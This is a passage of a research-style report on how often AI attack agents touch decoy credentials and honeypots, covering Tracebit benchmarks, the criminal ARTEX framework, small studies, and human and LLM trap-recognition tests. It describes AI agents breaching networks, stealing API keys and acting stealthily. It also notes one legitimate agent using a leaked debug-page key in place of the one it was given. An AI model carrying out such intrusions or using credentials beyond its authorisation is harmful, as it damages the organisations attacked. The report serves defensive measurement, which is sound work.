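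Transcripts from the comparison arm also show where agents look when no decoys are present. odiesec's *adaptive deception baseline*, a blog post by an independent researcher, describes 50 such runs from the same snapshot and starting account, completed before any decoys were placed. An evaluator who then puts decoys in the most visited places should disclose this, because it practically guarantees a high contact rate. If the whole baseline is run first and the provider updates its model or slows its service before the decoy runs, the evaluator may attribute the resulting change to the decoys. Alternating runs with and without decoys avoids this problem.

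### How much contact chance would produce

Suppose a network has *N* objects, of which *d* are decoys, and an agent reads *m* different objects at random. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* objects from *a*. The agent can make C(*N*, *m*) selections, and C(*N* − *d*, *m*) of them avoid every decoy, so:

P(at least one contact) = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

*Effectiveness of Port Hopping as a Moving Target Defense* uses a similar model, of balls drawn from an urn, to calculate how likely an attacker is to find a service that keeps changing its port number.

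In a network the size of Tracebit's, with *N* = 300, an agent that reads 50 objects has an 84% chance of touching at least one of ten decoys. The table gives the chance for other numbers.

| Decoys among 300 objects | 10 objects read | 20 read | 50 read | 100 read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10% | 19% | 42% | 71% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 30 | 66% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

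A contact rate of 84% could therefore reflect the density of the decoys rather than the agent's judgement. The number of different decoys the agent reads is more informative. An agent choosing at random would read *md*/*N* of them on average, or 1.7 in the example. An agent that reads four has read more than twice the expected number, although a random reader would do this in about 7% of runs. Since agents read different amounts, the evaluator should calculate the chance for each run from its own *m* and then average the results.

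The formula takes *m*, the number of files the agent opens, as given, but *m* is also a result. If an agent opens 200 files to find one password, it is exploring indiscriminately, even if it touches no more decoys than chance predicts. An agent that opens 15 files and touches two decoys may have been selective but found the decoys convincing.

Real agents choose what to read by name and folder rather than at random, and they often read everything in one place. The DeepSeek model that read a decoy secret in an earlier Tracebit test had listed 21 secrets, one of them a decoy. An agent that reads ten of those 21 at random has a 48% chance of reading the decoy, but entering all 300 resources into the formula gives 3%. The evaluator therefore has to count the objects that the agent was realistically choosing among. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024) goes further and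 gives each computer its own probability that the attacker will avoid it.

Evaluators seldom know those probabilities, but they can estimate them using a comparison arm, in which an ordinary file with a similar name takes the decoy's place. If agents open each file in six of ten runs, they are visiting that location equally often whether or not it holds a decoy.

A high density of decoys can reduce the attacker's success as well as raise the contact rate. In the simulations of *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023), two honeypots in a network of ten hosts cut the attacker's chance of exploiting every vulnerable host from 77% to 34%. In one series of experiments on networks of 20 to 50 hosts, Singer and colleagues used 10 honeypots and 50 decoy credentials. If the smallest network had 20 hosts plus the 10 honeypots, an attacker that picked five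 machines at random would hit at least one honeypot 89% of the time. An evaluator who wants to predict what would happen in a particular company should use a ratio of decoys to real objects that the company could maintain.

### Contact rate, time to first contact and lead time

The contact rate is the share of runs in which the agent makes at least one contact of a stated grade (listing, reading or using). Singer and colleagues instead report the share of commands that the agent directed at decoys, which was 88% to 92% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that gets stuck on a honeypot and sends it hundreds of commands can raise this share, but the repeated commands don't change the contact rate because it counts each run once.

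Time to first contact runs from the start of the attack to the first contact of the stated grade. Figures from decoys on the open internet are usually measured from a different starting point. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that half of AWS's new decoys that imitate AI services are first attacked within 107 minutes of going online. That time depends mainly on how many attackers are scanning the internet. In a range, the time to first contact also depends on how fast the model's provider responds, so it helps to give the number of actions before first contact as well.

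Lead time is the interval from the first decoy alert to the first critical action. It is negative if the alert comes after the action, as it would for the informed attacker that touched decoys only after taking the data. The evaluator should specify the critical action before the runs begin, because lead time to the first stolen file can be much shorter than lead time to administrator rights. The evaluator should also start the count when the alert would reach a defender, not when the attacker touches the decoy.

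Any measure of detection time needs clearly defined start and end points. For one session, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the defender noticed suspicious connections within 54 seconds, but their summary of results gives about 20 minutes from the attacker's start to first detection. The two times were presumably measured from different starting points.

A run has a lead time only if it includes both an alert and a critical action. If the agent reaches its goal without triggering an alert, the defender had no warning, and leaving the run out makes the decoys look more effective than they were. Runs with an alert but no critical action have no end point from which to calculate a lead time. It is clearer to report the number of runs in each of these two groups beside the median lead time. Percentages also need a stated denominator. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that canaries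 gave warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% "of those runs", which could mean all 951 runs in Tracebit's benchmark or only those in which the model became an administrator.

### Runs without contact

A run can end without contact for several reasons, and only one of them is evidence of caution. The transcript usually shows which applies:

- The agent noticed the decoy and left it alone. It may have listed a key and written that the name looked suspicious.
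- The agent took a direct route to its goal and never came near a decoy.
- The model refused the task, or its provider blocked it.
- The sensor failed. The transcript shows the agent reading the decoy, but no alert exists.
- The agent was too weak to reach the decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, for instance, agents sent every export request to an address that did not exist.

Sensor failures should count as contacts that the defender would have missed. How to treat refusals is less obvious. In *Making attacking agents pay*, Tracebit excluded refusals, provider blocks and technical failures from its 773 assessments so that it would not credit the decoys with stopping those runs. This is reasonable for a study of agents that are willing to attack, but some decoys contain text meant to make a model refuse, and excluding a run where that text worked discards the decoy's effect. The evaluator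 can report one rate for all runs that started and another for runs in which the agent reached the part of the network that held decoys, and state how many runs were excluded from each arm.

Runs without contact also complicate the average time to first contact. In an invented example of ten runs, each limited to 120 minutes, six agents touch a decoy, after 4, 6, 9, 15, 22 and 40 minutes. Of the other four, one refuses after a minute, two reach their goal after 18 and 25 minutes, and one runs out of time. The average time to first contact among the six is 16 minutes, but only four of the ten agents have touched a decoy by then. The median over all ten is 31 minutes if the runs without contact are ranked last.

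The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard remedy from medical statistics, can mislead here. It assumes that a run that stopped early would otherwise have gone on like the others and might still have led to contact. Applied to these ten runs, it gives a 79% chance of contact by minute 40, although only 60% of the agents made contact. The assumption is reasonable when a server crashes for unrelated reasons, but not when an agent has finished its attack and has no reason to continue. For runs of the second kind, the evaluator should use a cumulative incidence curve, which shows the share of all runs with contact by each minute and counts finishing or refusing as a different outcome. In this example the curve levels off at 60%.

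Published studies that measure how long an attack takes differ in how they count failed attacks. Singer and colleagues assign a failed attack the maximum time for the environment, which keeps the run in the average but understates how long the attack would have needed. Tracebit averages the time to the first objective over successful runs only, and also publishes progress curves that include every run. Its average is fair when nearly all runs succeed, as they did at baseline, where 70 of 71 reached an objective. It is much less informative for the combination of all nine techniques, where only 13 of 70 did.

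### What ten runs can show

With ten runs per condition, the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If contact occurs in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for the contact rate is 49% to 94% after eight contacts in ten runs, and 24% to 76% after five in ten. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when all or none of the runs include a contact. For ten contacts in ten runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. For no contacts in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 0% to 28%, so an agent that avoided every decoy in the test might still touch one in a quarter of future runs.

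Comparing models is even harder. If one model touches decoys in eight of ten runs and another in five of ten, a gap at least that large would arise 35% of the time between models that are equally likely to touch them. With forty runs, the interval around an 80% contact rate narrows to between 65% and 90%.

Pooling runs from several models produces narrower intervals, but those intervals are for the average across the models. Ten runs of each of seven models can give a precise average for those seven. They are much less useful for predicting how an eighth model would behave, because runs of the same model in the same network tend to resemble each other.

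### What a report should disclose

The evaluator should report enough detail for a reader to recalculate the chance baseline and see what happened to every run. The report should give the number of objects of each kind in the network, the number and type of decoys, whether they were on the path, and how the evaluator chose their places. It should also include the prompt (with any instruction about stealth or decoys), the model version, the time limit, the reset between runs, and the result of a sensor test. The evaluator should define the grade of contact and the critical action, and publish the transcripts if that is safe.

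For example, an evaluator might report ten runs in fresh copies of a 300-object network with ten decoys. Eight agents read at least one decoy, a contact rate of 80% with a 95% interval of 49% to 94%. Of the other two, one refused the task at the start and one reached the database without reading a decoy. The nine agents that attacked read 50 objects each, so random reading would have produced contact in 76% of the ten runs on average. The agents therefore touched decoys about as often as chance predicts, and the test gives no reason to call them careless or cautious.

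## How often AI agents touch decoys

In published tests, the rate at which AI agents touch decoys varies from zero to 100%. The highest rates come from Tracebit's AWS range, and the lowest from one of Ghifiardi's tests, in which the agent had an easier way to reach its goal. The tests differ too much for an average to be useful, but their designs explain much of the variation.

### A benchmark of 951 attacks

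In June 2026, Tracebit published a benchmark in which ten models started with low-privilege access to its AWS range and tried to become administrators. Brucato reports that becoming an administrator took 14 minutes on average, which can only cover successful runs. In 95.9% of cases, canaries warned the defender before the attack succeeded, and the median warning came 8 minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

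The 95.9% warning rate almost certainly applies only to runs in which the model took over the account. Brucato writes "95.9% of compromising runs", but also uses the phrase "of those runs", which could mean all 951. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, the page that advertises the webinar, has the same ambiguous wording. The webinar replays agents attacking the same account with and without canaries, and a run without canaries cannot produce a warning. If even 40 of the 951 runs had no canaries, the share of all runs with a warning could not reach 95.9%.

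The figure is not a contact rate, because it leaves out every run in which the model failed, whether or not the model touched a canary. In the remaining 4.1%, the alert may have come too late or not at all. The figure doesn't separate the two, even though a company that gets a late alert at least learns that it has an intruder.

Brucato does not say how many runs ended in a takeover, but a later study allows a rough estimate. In July, Tracebit tested the five most capable models from its earlier research in an account without decoys, and they became administrators in 57% of runs on average. At that rate, about 540 of the 951 runs would have ended in a takeover, and about 22 of those would have had no timely warning. Both estimates are probably too high, because the benchmark also included weaker models.

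Even those five models differed widely. In the July runs without decoys, Claude Opus 4.8 became an administrator 93% of the time, GLM 5.2 did so 64% of the time, and Kimi K2.6 did so least often. Few of the runs behind the 95.9% come from models that seldom take over the account, so the percentage mostly describes the strongest attackers. The pooled figure also can't show whether one unusually careful model or all ten produced the runs without a timely warning.

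Subtracting 8 minutes from 14 does not give the time agents take to touch a canary, because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and because the first critical action may come before administrator access. The 8 minutes may also be out of date. In October, Tracebit reported that 41 of 71 baseline runs with newer models reached an objective within 5 minutes. Those objectives include reading protected data, which can be easier than becoming an administrator, so a company that mainly wants to protect its data should not count on 8 minutes.

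The July study also included runs with a single decoy secret, and Tracebit reports that none of them completed an attack path without raising an alert. This result covers few runs, although it sounds stronger than the June result. The secret contained a Context Bomb (text meant to make the model stop), and only 15% of the runs with the decoy completed any attack path. If about half of the study's 152 runs had the decoy, roughly a dozen completed one.

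### ARTEX in Tracebit's range

In July, Tracebit ran the models in two general-purpose coding tools, OpenCode and Claude Code. In November it tested ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing framework that criminals use. In a penetration test, a company hires someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The operator gives ARTEX a goal, and a team of AI agents works out how to reach it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, a GitHub user called Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. The operator must connect it to a model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI found that attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable and show no obvious guardrails when the operator presents the attack as a penetration test.

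The FBI traces criminal use of ARTEX back to at least August. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several cases. Microsoft says Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments through a compromised supplier. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the group had breached. The security company CrowdStrike says the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine. In South Korea, police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations, most of them with ARTEX. The developer removed the program from GitHub on 8 October, but modified copies still circulate.

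ARTEX agents are noisy. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* recounts what Google's incident responders saw in real intrusions. One agent listed over 110,000 directory objects from a single domain controller. Another used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the victim's users. An agent that behaves like this is likely to touch any decoys present.

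Tracebit ran a fork called AntiFox with six models, which again started with limited permissions in the AWS range. This time the range held nine traps, including a fake security report that labelled genuinely vulnerable resources as honeypots. Agents touched a canary in all 59 runs.

| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first canary contact | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
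| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

Agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 94% to 100% for the contact rate. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they were repeated tests of six models in one environment.

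A rate of 100% reflects how widely ARTEX searches more than how convincing the decoys are. Tracebit published a picture of an ARTEX panel that shows 248 of 349 assets tested. An agent that picked 248 of 349 objects at random would find a single decoy 71% of the time. If there were nine decoys, it would miss all of them about once in 90,000 runs. The panel may not come from one of the 59 runs, and an "asset" may not be the same as a resource. But with coverage anywhere near that level, an agent could hardly avoid touching a decoy unless it was deliberately trying to.

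The table's times are a poor guide to how long defenders would have to act on an alert. For GLM-5.3, the median times of first contact and first objective are 45 minutes apart, but the contact time covers nine runs and the objective time only the five that reached an objective. The traps were also meant to waste the agents' time. ARTEX agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps, compared with 11 of 59 with them. A company with only ordinary canaries might receive an equally early alert but have much less time to act on it.

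### Tracebit's stake and the search for replications

All the results so far come from Tracebit, which sells the canaries it tested. The company designed the network, placed the decoys, scored the runs and chose what to publish. In its October study, Tracebit calls its view of deception "naturally biased". The company also develops new traps in the same range where it measures them. Tracebit says an engineer tunes, scraps or keeps a prototype depending on whether it changed the attacker's score. A trap that reaches a published test has therefore probably already done well against similar agents in that range.

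This is a bigger problem for claims about stopping attacks than for counts of contact, because a contact is a logged event that leaves little room for interpretation. The choices that could inflate a contact rate are mostly made earlier, when testers decide where to put the decoys and what to tell the agent.

No outside group appears to have repeated any of these studies. Singer and colleagues, who are independent of Tracebit, also saw agents fall for decoys. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet aimed about nine in ten of its commands at decoys. They used a different network and a much older model, so their result supports Tracebit's general finding but not its percentages.

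Amazon has seen ARTEX agents touch decoys during real crimes. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy sensors, captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents were stealing keys to paid AI services and pooling them to fund further attacks. It adds that some of Amazon's decoys looked like services that give access to language models, and that the agents sent them requests containing their working memory, including records of the campaigns. The agents presumably took the decoys for a free supply of computing.

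Another decoy imitated an MCP server, a connector that lets AI models use tools. One of its tools handed out fake cloud credentials. Clubic reports that the attacker tested the credentials within ten seconds, then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes and tried five ways of copying out the fake data. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), the attacker called the right tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have worked as fast, but could not have called tools its author had never seen.

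Amazon's cases show that criminals' agents use decoys even when no researcher has told them to explore a test network. The cases don't provide a contact rate, because a decoy sensor records only the attackers that reach it and nobody knows how many agents went past.

### Optional Traps: decoys beside a real leak

Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, ran four small studies that are the best available check on what decoys add. The target was a web service that held invented records and released them to any program with a valid key. Its one deliberate weakness was a debug page that revealed the real key.

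In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside this weakness. One was a backup file containing a canary key. Another was an old internal interface that the service's public files mentioned. In one mode, this interface answered with endless links to further pages. The attacker was a model with 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size), small enough to run on a local machine. In both sessions with decoys, the model requested none of them. It read the real key on the debug page and exported the records after six requests, in about a minute.

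These two sessions provide very little data, and the second may just repeat the first, because both used the same random seed and the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), 8,030. In a third session, without decoys, the model found the key but tried wrong addresses until time ran out. The outcomes alone would therefore suggest that decoys help attackers. Still, one clear case shows that an agent with a working route can skip every decoy next to that route.

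### Optional Traps: a decoy in place of the leak

For the second study, Ghifiardi wrote down the procedure in advance and ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, split evenly across three conditions. In the first, the debug page leaked the real key. In the second, called hardened, it returned an error. In the third, it displayed a canary key, and the service blocked for 15 minutes any client that used it.

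| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The difference between the leak and canary conditions is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ghifiardi compared sessions that shared a seed using McNemar's test, which considers only pairs with different outcomes. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. If the defence had no effect, the probability of such a result would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about 2 in a million.

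Closing the leak accounts for the whole drop in thefts. The hardened service also lost no records, so the canary key prevented no additional thefts. Many studies of deception have no hardened condition, and without one Ghifiardi would probably have credited the decoy with stopping 20 thefts. But the comparison could not have favoured the decoy, because hardening had already reduced thefts to zero. To test whether decoys prevent anything that hardening does not, a researcher would have to leave a second weakness open and see whether blocking the agent at the canary keeps it from reaching that weakness.

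The canary identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, a rate of 95% (Wilson interval 76% to 99%). All 20 agents read the page with the canary key, but one submitted a different credential, which the service did not recognize. The rate is largely a result of the design, because the task told the model which page to look at and where to export the records. It measures whether an agent uses a key it has been sent to fetch, not whether the agent would have found the key unaided.

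### Optional Traps: blocking the attacker

The third study involved no language model. A script on Google Cloud logged in to an OpenCanary decoy and then tried to export records from a service, using a valid key that the service had accepted moments earlier. In a single measurement, the service refused the key at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. Here the decoy's alert did prevent access that the attacker would otherwise have had. The sensor and the service ran side by side, so the alert did not have to wait for a cloud provider's log.

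In the fourth study, a group of agents attacked the service while one agent used it legitimately. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the service blocked five of the six agents, including the legitimate one. Although its instructions contained the correct key, the legitimate agent opened the debug page, used the key it found there instead, and lost access.

The larger model's legitimate agent saw the canary key in one test and did not use it. A single mistake by a small model isn't enough for a company to estimate how often this would happen, but it weakens the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. An employee normally has no reason to try a password from a debug page, whereas an AI assistant may try whatever looks useful for its task. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence of intrusion, and responding with limited, easily reversed measures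 such as the 15-minute block.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table below sets the results beside the decoys' positions and the runs that each result covers.

| Study and attacker | Decoys | Runs counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brucato, ten models | Canaries in an AWS range | Runs that took over the account | Warning in time in 95.9% |
| Tracebit, five models | One secret among about 300 resources | Runs that completed an attack path | Alert in all |
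| Tracebit, ARTEX with six models | Nine traps in an AWS range | All 59 runs | Contact in all |
| Ghifiardi, 9.7-billion-parameter model | Beside a leaked real key | Both sessions with decoys | No contact |
| Ghifiardi, 4-billion-parameter model | In place of the leaked key | All 20 sessions with the decoy | Used in 19 |
| Ghifiardi, group of 9.7-billion-parameter agents | In place of the leaked key | Five attackers in one test | Used by three |

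Placement probably matters most, because an agent that needs a key will try the one it finds. The 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored every decoy when a real key was available, but three of five attackers running on the same model used the canary when it replaced that key. The two tests had different tasks and limits, so the comparison is imperfect.

Tracebit's decoys are closer to the attacker's path than a count of 300 resources suggests. One of the ten attack paths in the July study was to collect credentials by reading stored secrets, and the decoy was a stored secret. An agent on that path has no obvious reason to skip the decoy while reading the other secrets. An agent that took over the account by changing its own permissions could in principle have avoided the secrets.

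The wording of the task affects how many of these paths an agent tries. In the July study, Tracebit told its agents to explore the environment fully and maximize their impact, while acting stealthily where possible. Telling agents to explore fully and maximize impact leads them towards decoys, because an agent that has found one route to administrator access is supposed to keep looking for others. Ghifiardi's first agent had a single goal and stopped once it had the records. None of these studies varied only the breadth of the task, although the June benchmark varied another part of the prompt by warning some agents about deception. An evaluator could test the effect of breadth by using the same network for every run and asking for one named file in half the runs and everything of value in the rest.

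A higher density of decoys raises the contact rate only if the agent explores. The web service in Ghifiardi's first study was tiny, so decoys made up a large share of what an attacker could find, but an agent that needs only six requests will probably miss them. ARTEX agents search so widely that they would probably touch a decoy even if there were only a few among hundreds of objects.

A model's ability can raise or lower the rate. Up to a point, better attackers touch more decoys, because weak agents may fail before they reach one. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, six agents shared one computer and had about five turns each before time ran out, and none of the attackers used the canary. In the July study, Tracebit found that the most damaging attacks nearly always took agents far enough into the account to read the decoy.

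Beyond that point, a better attacker might need fewer steps or recognize more decoys. In October, Tracebit reported that more capable models were harder to deceive, a finding that runs against its commercial interest. GPT-6 Astra may be an example in the ARTEX results. It first touched a canary after a median of more than 12 minutes, three times as long as the next slowest model, although it still touched one in all ten runs. Astra may have been more careful, or it may only have been slower. The ARTEX framework could also have caused the delay, since Astra's baseline runs in October, without ARTEX, lasted only 9 minutes on average. Counting the actions before first contact would help separate these explanations.

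## AI agents and human intruders compared

Human intruders might have touched just as many of the same decoys, so a contact rate near 100% does not show that decoys work especially well on AI agents. According to Ghifiardi, earlier researchers established that deception detects human intruders and then argued that it should work on language models too. Two studies of people provide a baseline. The Tularosa study was a live exercise with professional attackers, and Honeyquest was a questionnaire. Researchers have since put the Honeyquest questions to AI models, so the models' answers can be compared directly with people's.

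### Professional attackers in a network half full of decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which more than 130 red teamers (professionals who attack networks to test them) tried to penetrate a simulated company. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy hosts and whether the instructions mentioned deception, which produced four groups, including a control group with no decoys and no warning.

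Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the 139 participants. Each spent a day alone on a copy of a network with 50 real machines. Two of the groups also had 50 decoys on the network, which answered scans almost exactly like real machines. No exploit worked against a decoy, but exploits often fail against real machines too, so a failure did not reveal a decoy. The participants played intruders who had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible without endangering later operations. The informed groups read one extra sentence: "There may be deception on the network."

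| Average per participant | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detectable attacks with EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Decoys selected as targets in Metasploit, an attack tool | None present | None present | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Minutes to first decoy alert | None present | None present | 20.6 | 11.7 |

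The decoys hindered the attackers. Participants targeted an average of 23 real machines when decoys were present and 32 when they were not. Valuable system files were copied by 6 of the roughly 60 people in the groups with decoys and 13 of the roughly 60 in the groups without them, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

Participants who had been warned that deception was possible triggered their first alert sooner and selected twice as many decoys as targets. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants went looking for the deception, and one participant reported wasting a lot of time on this. In an earlier pilot study, the researchers told participants specifically to expect decoy systems, and those participants started more slowly. The vague wording of the warning in Tularosa may therefore explain part of the result.

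Participants who faced decoys but were not warned about them tended to repeat failed attacks. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The researchers suggest that these participants blamed themselves or their tools. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that red teamers who believed deception was in use were more likely to report confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

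The share of participants who touched a decoy is a poor measure here, because half of the 100 hosts were decoys and someone who picked five hosts at random would hit at least one decoy 97% of the time. The share of activity aimed at decoys is more useful. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues counted 710 commands that contained a decoy's address, which they report as 52% of all commands with an address, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

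The true share may be lower. If about 60 participants targeted 23 real machines each, they named real machines roughly 1,370 times, and the 710 times they named decoys equal 52% of that number. Decoys would then make up about a third of the total, close to their 35% share of network packets. Either way, these professionals did not favour the decoys over real machines.

*The Moonraker Study*, a smaller experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception planted on individual machines instead of fake machines added to the network. The deception prevented participants from completing a data theft task and left them more confused and surprised.

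### Honeyquest: marking what to attack

Live exercises are expensive, and each can test only a few decoys. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) replaced the network with text. Participants see what an intruder would see, such as a list of files. They can mark any line as one to attack or as a trap to avoid, or mark nothing and move on.

Of the 174 questions the researchers wrote, 80 were neutral, 23 contained a sign of a real weakness, and 71 contained a planted trap, sometimes alongside a real weakness. For example, a file called keys.json might be a trap, while an outdated Apache web server is a real weakness. The participants, 35 security professionals and 12 capture-the-flag players, knew that some questions contained traps. The median participant answered 59 questions and took 19 seconds on each.

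The participants marked the trap for attack in 37% of answers and recognized it as a trap in 15%. They marked the real weakness for attack in 44%. Each of these rates covers marks on one particular line. The attack rate for neutral questions was also 44%, but it includes attack marks on any line, so it is not comparable with the others.

The participants were still fairly selective. Kahlhofer and colleagues report that 3.62% of all lines were trap lines. Each of the 71 trap questions has at least one trap line, so the average question must have at least 11 lines. Participants made 1.8 marks per answer, so they marked at most about 16% of lines for any reason. They therefore marked trap lines for attack more than twice as often as they marked an average line for any reason.

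Obvious traps could still attract attacks. Participants attacked passwords.txt in 46% of answers, more often than the average trap, although they identified it as a trap in 49%. The best-disguised traps were less effective. Participants rarely noticed a fake logging address or a request that changed hidden settings, so they neither attacked nor avoided them.

Honeyquest seems better suited to ranking decoys than to predicting how often intruders will touch them. For three file names that other researchers had placed on public file-sharing services, Honeyquest's ranking matched the order in which real visitors tried to download them. But marking a line takes a second and has no consequences. When participants marked a trap and at least one other line for attack, they marked the trap first in only 36% of cases. In the other cases, a real intruder might have succeeded with the first choice and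 never reached the trap. Kahlhofer and colleagues caution against relying on this order, because participants may have just read from top to bottom.

### The same questions put to 21 models

Prinos, Brush and Denton, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, gave the 174 questions to 21 AI models in 2026. They reported the results in the preprint *Honeyquest for LLMs*, and the company presents them to security executives in the white paper *Hacking the Hackers*. The results cover 10,962 decisions, which equals 21 × 174 × 3, so each model apparently answered every question three times.

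The models marked the trap for attack 78.5% of the time, more than twice the human rate of 37%. They also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for humans. The gap appears in all four kinds of text:

| Text shown | Traps attacked by models | Traps attacked by humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server configuration files | 87% | 54% |
| Replies from a web server | 84% | 36% |
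| Requests to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

All 21 models exceeded the human rate of 37%. Their rates ranged from 61%, for Kimi K2 Thinking, to 92%, which four models shared. The white paper puts all of them above "the best human attackers", but the 37% is an average over all human answers. Horizon3.ai's page for the white paper more accurately calls it the human baseline. Calling the 47 people red teamers is also too generous, since most of the professionals build security products and most of the game players are graduate students.

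Horizon3.ai concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. This is true across the full ranking, in which a small security model, Foundation-Sec 8B, had the second-lowest trap rate (63%). But newer versions of the same model took fewer traps. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Two model families are too few to establish a trend, and a model can lower its trap rate by marking fewer lines of every kind.

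### Poor judgement or a low threshold

The models may have attacked more traps because they were worse than people at telling traps from real weaknesses, or because they were readier to mark both. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these explanations. Let *H* be the share of real weaknesses marked for attack and *F* the share of traps marked for attack. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

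*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0. The discrimination score *d*′ is 0 for someone who marks traps and real weaknesses equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion *c* is negative for someone who marks lines readily and positive for someone who marks them reluctantly.

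| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 models | 77.6% | 78.5% | −0.03 | −0.77 |
| 47 humans | 44% | 37% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

These scores are simple arithmetic on the pooled percentages, not figures from either research team. They suggest that neither group could distinguish traps from real weaknesses to any useful degree. The groups differed mainly in their criterion, the threshold for marking. If the humans had kept their discrimination score but adopted the models' criterion, they would have attacked about 75% of the traps. The models' lower threshold therefore accounts for about 38 of the 41.5 percentage points between the two groups.

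The small human advantage in telling traps from real weaknesses may come from the choice of questions. The traps and the real weaknesses were mostly different objects, and some traps were easier to recognize than others. Two file names appeared in both roles. Humans attacked private-key.pem in 67% of answers when it was a real weakness and in 66% when it was a trap, and backup.tar.gz in 61% in both cases. The text was the same in both roles, so nobody could have told the trap from the real weakness. Kahlhofer and colleagues also note that a line of text often does not reveal whether a weakness is real.

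Pooling also hides differences between individuals. One model might discriminate well and another badly, yet their combined rates could give a score near zero. A better analysis would calculate both scores for each model and each person, using only traps and weaknesses of the same type.

Horizon3.ai gives no rate for neutral questions and no average number of marks per answer, so it is also unclear how readily the models mark lines in general. They may have marked nearly every line, or only lines that looked exploitable, which would include most of the traps. The second pattern would make sense for an attacker that loses nothing by making extra marks.

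The distinction matters less to a defender than to a researcher, because an agent that tries everything promising will set off decoys whatever the reason. An evaluator who treats the 78.5% as gullibility may expect it to be a stable property of the models, but a threshold is probably easier to change. For instance, the person running the agent could tell it to try only its best option or to give up a target at the first sign of a trap.

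### Models that name a trap and attack it

Horizon3.ai also searched the models' written reasoning for suspicion of traps. When a model had named a trap, it still attacked 73.4% of the time and marked the trap as something to avoid only 20% of the time. *Hacking the Hackers* calls this the recognition–action gap. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned a trap in 10% of its reasoning and attacked 68% of them.

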